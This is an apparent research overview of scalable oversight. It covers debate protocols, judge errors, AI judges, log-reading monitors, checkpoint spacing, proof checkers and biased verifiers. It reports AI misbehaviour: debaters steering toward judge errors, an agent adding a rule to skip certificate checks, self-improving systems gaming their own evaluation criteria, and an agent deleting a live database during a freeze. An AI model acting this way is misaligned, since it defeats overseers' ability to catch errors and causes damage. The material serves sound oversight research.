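The assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend fails here, even though Alice and Bob are equally able and are real opponents. Letting Bob win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere" would not help, because he could say the same about any long, honest argument.

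### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give Bob the easier job of estimating how likely each claim is to be true, rather than finding the mistake. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. After Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability for it, each round goes as follows:

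1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. A trusted random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which implies an answer to the current claim. Alice gains, and Bob loses, if that answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named.
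4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, people answer the remaining question themselves, and their answer takes the place of the random draw.

Obfuscation now helps Alice very little. For the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor and that each has a 90% chance of not containing it. These numbers fit Bob's view that *x* is not prime. Alice can't find a range where Bob is badly wrong, because that would require knowing where the factor is. Whichever range Alice picks, Bob is probably off by only ten percentage points, and by about one point if Alice uses the same trick again.

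A dishonest Bob could try to copy this against an honest Alice. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 subclaims that all have to be true, and Bob says that exactly one of them is false, without saying which. Bob is then completely wrong about the claim, but the probability he gives each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish this from the honest use of the same numbers, so it needs the argument's decomposition to be *ρ*-stable. This means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the answer to the main claim has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong.

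With *ρ* = 4, if Bob is 40 points off on a claim and his numbers are consistent, he must be at least ten points off on one of its subclaims. An honest Alice can trace the error from claim to subclaim, although it may shrink by a factor of four each round. The rewards therefore grow by the same factor each round. In a debate with three rounds before the last, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so exposing Bob's error late in the debate outweighs anything Alice lost earlier.

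People have to judge the last round because every earlier round only checks Bob's numbers against each other. An estimator whose false beliefs were consistent would pass all of those checks, much as a program that multiplies by 5 passes every test of linearity even if it should multiply by another number.

If *d* is the number of rounds before the last, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, provided it can answer every subclaim. A prover that is often wrong earns less than this on average, whether or not its arguments are stable. Instability can therefore cause the protocol to reject a correct argument, but it doesn't help a false one. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because every step has to hold.

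The theorem has practical limits too. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds before the last, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256, a weak training signal. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* = 10. Bob's best strategy may also depend on Alice's. The guarantee against false answers holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to a particular question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

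### When the cost depends on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the result depends too delicately on the subclaims, and Alice loses, or picks one at random for the next round.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one is enough to make it false, and a random check may find that error only 2% of the time.

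For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a nonnegative weight *t*ᵢ, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. He uses the weights with the smallest sum, which is the sensitivity *ρ*, and picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/*ρ*. In the example with 66 papers, each paper has a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, *ρ* is 50, and for the contract it is 10,000.

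Bob catches a false claim in each round with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so he succeeds in all *d* rounds with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*). If *ρ* is at most 4 and there are three rounds, this probability is at least 1/64, and 293 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. The full tree of claims, with 99 branches at each level, has 970,299 endpoints.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for every individual question, and it makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training more stable. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Their count of questions includes those Bob answers by predicting people, so the result doesn't conflict with the single human verdict in doubly-efficient debate, where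 Bob examines every step.

The calculation assumes that the judge never errs at the endpoints. An honest Alice would then win all 293 debates, so a single loss would prove that Alice's answer was false. If the judge makes random mistakes on 1% of questions, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. The designer then has to compare loss rates, which are about 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these apart reliably takes around 1,500 debates.

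### Random and systematic judge error

Random errors like these differ from one person or occasion to the next, so a majority vote among several people removes most of them. A systematic error is one that most people make on the same question, and voting can't remove it.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models people as a random function *H* from questions to answers, and writes *M*(*H*) for the full computation that consults them. A debate theorem concerns whether training reaches the result of *M*(*H*). The safety of that result is a separate assumption, which requires *M* to ask enough people to overcome the noise in their answers and to cope with questions on which *H* is systematically wrong. Both the 2023 and the 2026 papers on debate leave systematic errors as an open problem.

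Debate can make a judge's systematic errors more harmful, because the debaters choose where the argument ends. If people misjudge 1% of questions, a skilled liar may be able to steer most of its debates to one of them. The digit experiment shows a mild form of this. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8s and 9s. For example, a 5 easily passed for an 8. Debate still reduced total mistakes by almost three quarters.

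Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people judging a debate might keep believing what they already thought. They argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' own capacity limits debate, and that nobody knew whether people were above it. They suggested using panels, selecting or training better judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge.

Experiments by Recchia and colleagues in 2025 give some reason for concern. The researchers asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a GPT-3.5 model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model answered three of the four questions correctly.

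After these conversations, participants were right 71% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate with one statement from each side. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy. These participants were less inclined to follow the model and did better on the questions it got wrong, but the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on questions the model got wrong, so that result needs to be replicated. The model was also weak by current standards, and no opponent replied to its arguments, so a full debate might help people more. The experiment shows that people who know a system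 can be wrong still tend to defer to it when they shouldn't.

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true statements to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can use this choice to convey information the question didn't call for.

### If an AI trained by debate becomes the judge

People can't judge every training debate. Irving and colleagues proposed that models trained to predict human verdicts should judge most of them, while people judge some of the same debates as a check. They expected a fairly weak model to be enough because they assumed that judging is easier than debating. Recursive oversight would go further. An AI system that had learned through debate to give correct answers would judge the next generation of debaters.

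The theorems still hold in that case, because the oracle in them can be any source of answers. But when a model *J* replaces people as the oracle, honest debate gives the result that *J* would reach if it could carry out the whole computation, rather than the result that people would reach. If *J* wrongly believes that a library function is safe, even a perfectly honest debate can end with a program that relies on it.

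The Lipschitz condition partly ties the answer to human judgement. If *K* is 4, the answer stays more likely right than wrong as long as *J* is within about 4.2 percentage points of ideal human judgement on every question. If each generation of judges drifts from the one before by at most half a percentage point, the judges stay within that margin for eight generations.

Debate training doesn't establish a limit on how often a model would err as a judge. The theorem on prover-estimator debate implies that, under its conditions, the trained prover is right on all but a small share of questions drawn from the training distribution. But a judge has to be right on the question where a debate ends, and the debaters influence which question that is. A model that is right on 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions where debates end.

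*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI-generated safety research, where training pressure shifts mistakes toward the kinds reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that AI systems' outputs are more correlated than people's because the systems share weights and training data. If *J* and the debaters come from the same model, Bob may overlook the same mistakes that *J* would.

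The original conclusion still holds if Bob can dispute *J*'s answers and the debate then continues through further subclaims until it reaches a question that a person answers. This takes more debates because the extra rounds reduce the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer in one debate. With *ρ* = 4, three extra rounds reduce it by a factor of 64. The extra rounds must also end in questions that people judge correctly. If *J*'s verdict is final, the theorems guarantee agreement with *J*, and any reason to think *J* is right has to come from outside the debate.

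## Whether the anchor must be human

The outside reason for trusting an AI judge need not come from a person. People who say that AI oversight needs a human anchor may be making any of three claims: that some information must come from outside the system, that a person must supply it, or that the information must keep arriving while the system runs. A thermostat, for example, constantly needs outside information, but it gets this from a thermometer, and a person only sets the target temperature occasionally.

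### The argument from identical records

The proof by Li and colleagues that reading the record alone can't certify every run has three premises:

1. Two possible runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but the system drifts from its goal in only one of them.
2. The monitor's verdict depends only on that record.
3. To certify runs, the monitor must be right about every possible one, with no false alarms and no missed drift.

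Such a pair of runs exists in some systems but not in others, and Li and colleagues accept that designers have to establish for each system whether it has one. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent has to update service A but can reach it only through an alias, which the network translates into an address. The alias leads to A on one network and to service B on another. If both services respond identically, the agent's inputs, actions and logs are the same in both runs, although it updates the wrong service in one of them. If the service sends back an authenticated identity, the records differ and the argument no longer applies.

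A more intelligent monitor does no better than a simple one if both read the same log, but an AI monitor with different access can help, for instance by looking up the alias in the network's address table. Li and colleagues prove that extra information makes a correct verdict possible exactly when any two runs with the same log and the same extra information also match in whether the system drifted. The extra information doesn't have to come from a person, and a person who read only the log would do no better than the monitors.

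The third premise is the easiest to give up, because few people demand a monitor that never errs. Suppose the alias sends one update in 1,000 to the wrong service. A monitor that approves everything is then right 99.9% of the time, although it misses every misdirected update. But knowing the 99.9% figure requires outside information. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of updates are misdirected, a person or program has to trace about 3,000 randomly chosen updates to their destination and find none misdirected. The sampling also has to continue, because the rate can change without any change in the logs. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out statistical assurance, but that assurance still needs cases with known answers as an anchor.

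No algorithm can tell, for every possible AI system, whether the system will keep its goal forever. Given any computer program, one can build a system that runs it one step at a time, pursuing the right goal until the program stops and a different goal after that. An algorithm that could tell whether this system will always keep its goal could also tell whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. The result doesn't apply to guarantees over a fixed number of steps, which a designer can check by simulation, or to restricted kinds of system. It also gives no reason to prefer a human anchor, since nobody has shown that people can solve the problem either.

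The part of Li and colleagues' conclusion that requires humans is that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's goal. This is close to true by definition, because Li and colleagues define the principal as the person or institution that holds that authority. The claim still has practical consequences. If the coding agent proposes a release that would change what service A is for, no log or test can determine whether the release should go ahead, so somebody has to decide. But the claim requires people only for decisions about goals.

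### How often to check

Li and colleagues' spacing formula allows at most 13 steps between checks if each step is 95% reliable and the target is a 50% chance of no errors between checks. Raising the reliability to 99% increases the limit to 68 steps, while keeping it at 95% and raising the target to 90% reduces the limit to two.

In the 100-step example, the upper bound on failure is 3.83% with eight checkpoints and 0.99% with a single check at the end, so the formula doesn't show that frequent checks make the final result more reliable.

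The two bounds measure different events. A 13-step stretch contains an error with probability at most 1 − 0.95¹³, or 48.7%, and the check leaves that error in place 1% of the time. Each checkpoint therefore fails with probability at most 0.487%, and the chance that at least one of the eight fails is at most

1 − (1 − 0.00487)⁸ ≈ 3.83%.

This includes cases in which a later checkpoint repairs the error. With a single check at the end, the bound is

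(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) × 0.01 ≈ 0.99%,

which includes only runs that are still wrong after the check. Li and colleagues warn that these bounds can't show which schedule is better.

A fairer comparison counts wrong final results under both schedules. Suppose every check repairs a faulty state 99% of the time, however old the error is, and nothing else repairs errors. Eight checkpoints then leave the final result wrong about 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.99% for one final check. But two independent checks at the end would reduce this to about 0.01%.

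The case for frequent checks therefore depends on the damage that can occur before the end, some of which is permanent or hard to reverse. Li and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Checks have to come before actions like this, regardless of where the formula would place them.

Frequent checks also save work. In the example, a run completes about 19 correct steps on average before its first error, so a reviewer at the end may have to redo about 80 steps. Checkpoints usually limit this to 13 steps. An early mistake may also be harder for the final reviewer to repair once many later steps depend on it, in which case the 99% figure is too optimistic. Earlier errors can also cause later ones. In experiments that Li and colleagues cite, this happened in models that answered without extended reasoning, while a model that reasoned at length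 stayed fairly stable. Li and colleagues leave open whether intermediate checks are worth the resources they use.

### Proof checkers and specifications

The clearest example of an anchor that is not a person is a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that a model's tendency to invent things does no harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify separately.

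Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines along the way. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. But anyone who trusts the checker only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2.

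It is much harder to state what people want from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. They assume that the processor and operating system behave as the researchers modeled them.

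The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers converted these tests automatically. The proofs then covered every input under the size limit, not just those the tests had tried. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

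These guarantees are valuable, but a document reader could return the wrong text for every file and still satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. That proof covers more of what the code does, because people had already written down what it should do.

Trust therefore moves from the code to the specification and the model of the machine. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software kit into a formal language and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real, but point out that a checked proof establishes only that a formal model of the code meets a particular specification. They write for a verification company, which has an interest in presenting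 specification as the hard part. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can have bugs.

Proof checking can't reveal whether a specification matches what people wanted, because the proof and the checker's verdict are the same either way. An AI system can draft the specification, but someone then needs another way to compare the draft with people's intentions.

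### Running code and experiments

Tests and experiments can provide outside information even where nobody can write a complete specification. If an AI system claims to have made a program faster, running the program shows whether it did, regardless of an AI reviewer's opinion. But the result is only as reliable as the measurement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that revise themselves in response to feedback, cites a case in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness on an outside measure fell.

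In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, one agent rewrote both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority had vouched for, so the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A flawed automatic anchor, in this case the benchmark, can therefore cause damage that remains after the flaw is fixed.

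Pu and colleagues add that a system able to change its own evaluation criteria can raise its scores by changing what the scores measure. Designers who rely on tests therefore have to prevent the system from altering them and check that they remain valid as the system changes.

### How well people check

People could in principle notice what a specification or benchmark leaves out, but they may not look closely enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines code review in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. These figures suggest that reviewers make roughly as many comments as before, but on almost three times as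 much code. The lower comment rate could partly reflect cleaner code, so it is only an indirect measure of attention.

Human reviewers may also rely on the same evidence as automatic checks. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer who does this adds little to what the tests already check. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

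Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Adding a person to a more accurate AI system can therefore reduce accuracy. An average over many tasks doesn't show how well people catch rare disasters or deliberate sabotage, and catching these may be the main reason to involve people. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how well a human check corrects errors in the actual oversight arrangement, since people can also replace correct results with wrong ones.

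### Training with an imperfect verifier

A verifier's consistent errors matter even more when a model trains on the examples the verifier approves. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that generate their own data, keep the examples a verifier accepts, and retrain on them. The verifier can be a person or a better model.

Their theory concerns linear regression, in which a model estimates the coefficients *θ*\* that relate inputs to outputs. The verifier has its own approximate idea of the coefficients, centred on *θ*_c, and accepts an example if the output is close enough to what *θ*_c predicts. Let *θ̂*ₖ be the model's estimate after *k* rounds. If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, then

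E‖*θ̂*ₖ − *θ*_c‖² → 0.

The model therefore ends up with the verifier's central belief, whether or not that belief is true. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the result.

Early progress can hide this. In a simplified example with one coefficient, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. The table leaves out random noise.

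| Rounds | Poor model's estimate | Its error | Good model's estimate | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| Many | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

A verifier that helps a poor model can harm a good one. The poor model's error falls to an eighth of its starting value in two rounds, then rises, but ends lower than it began. The good model gets worse from the start.

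Yi and colleagues found the predicted drift in simulations with a biased verifier. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score was 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 digits. With weaker verifiers, the generator levelled off earlier or got worse, and retraining without a verifier severely damaged the images.

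An imperfect verifier can thus be much better than none, at least for a while. The theorem covers only linear regression, and the experiments used small models, so it is unknown how fast a large language model would drift, if at all. But the result applies equally to human verifiers, because a person with a consistent bias has the same effect as a biased model. Correcting that bias takes information from another source, such as new measurements, because using the same verifier more often doesn't remove it.

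### Two positions on human approval

*Comprehension Audits* supports a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The paper considers approval meaningless if the approver doesn't understand the work, and it rejects AI review as a substitute for human understanding "in the absence of a proof of adequacy".

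Its proposal resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible, who have to explain it without AI help. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it. If a quarter of a company's research contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Nobody has piloted the scheme. It would also test people's understanding of the work, which is easier to measure than their ability to notice its mistakes.

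The start-up Recursive wants to automate the whole research process. Its AI is meant to propose ideas, run experiments, validate the results and choose what to try next, including experiments on how to improve itself safely. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* quotes the company as saying, "If we can close that loop properly, we can automate the scientific method itself". The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes it as calling recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence". Recursive's co-founder Tim Rocktäschel argues that knowledge can grow too fast for people to absorb, in which case requiring human understanding would limit progress to a human pace.

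Others describe the loss of human review as unavoidable. *Comprehension Audits* quotes an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who says there is "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what one copy of the company's Astra model has produced. According to roon, people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Recursive's plan still uses outside information, since experiments provide it and the company sets the goal. The dispute is over whether people must also understand the work in between. *Comprehension Audits* notes that Recursive acknowledges safety is an open research problem, which is a fair objection to removing people now. But nobody has proved that human review is adequate either, and the evidence on reviewers' attention is discouraging.

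*Comprehension Audits* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies to have an AI system deliberately try to sabotage research, then see whether their oversight catches it. Companies could run this test with human reviewers, AI reviewers and both together to see what each group misses. Some evidence already supports combining them. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer to use.
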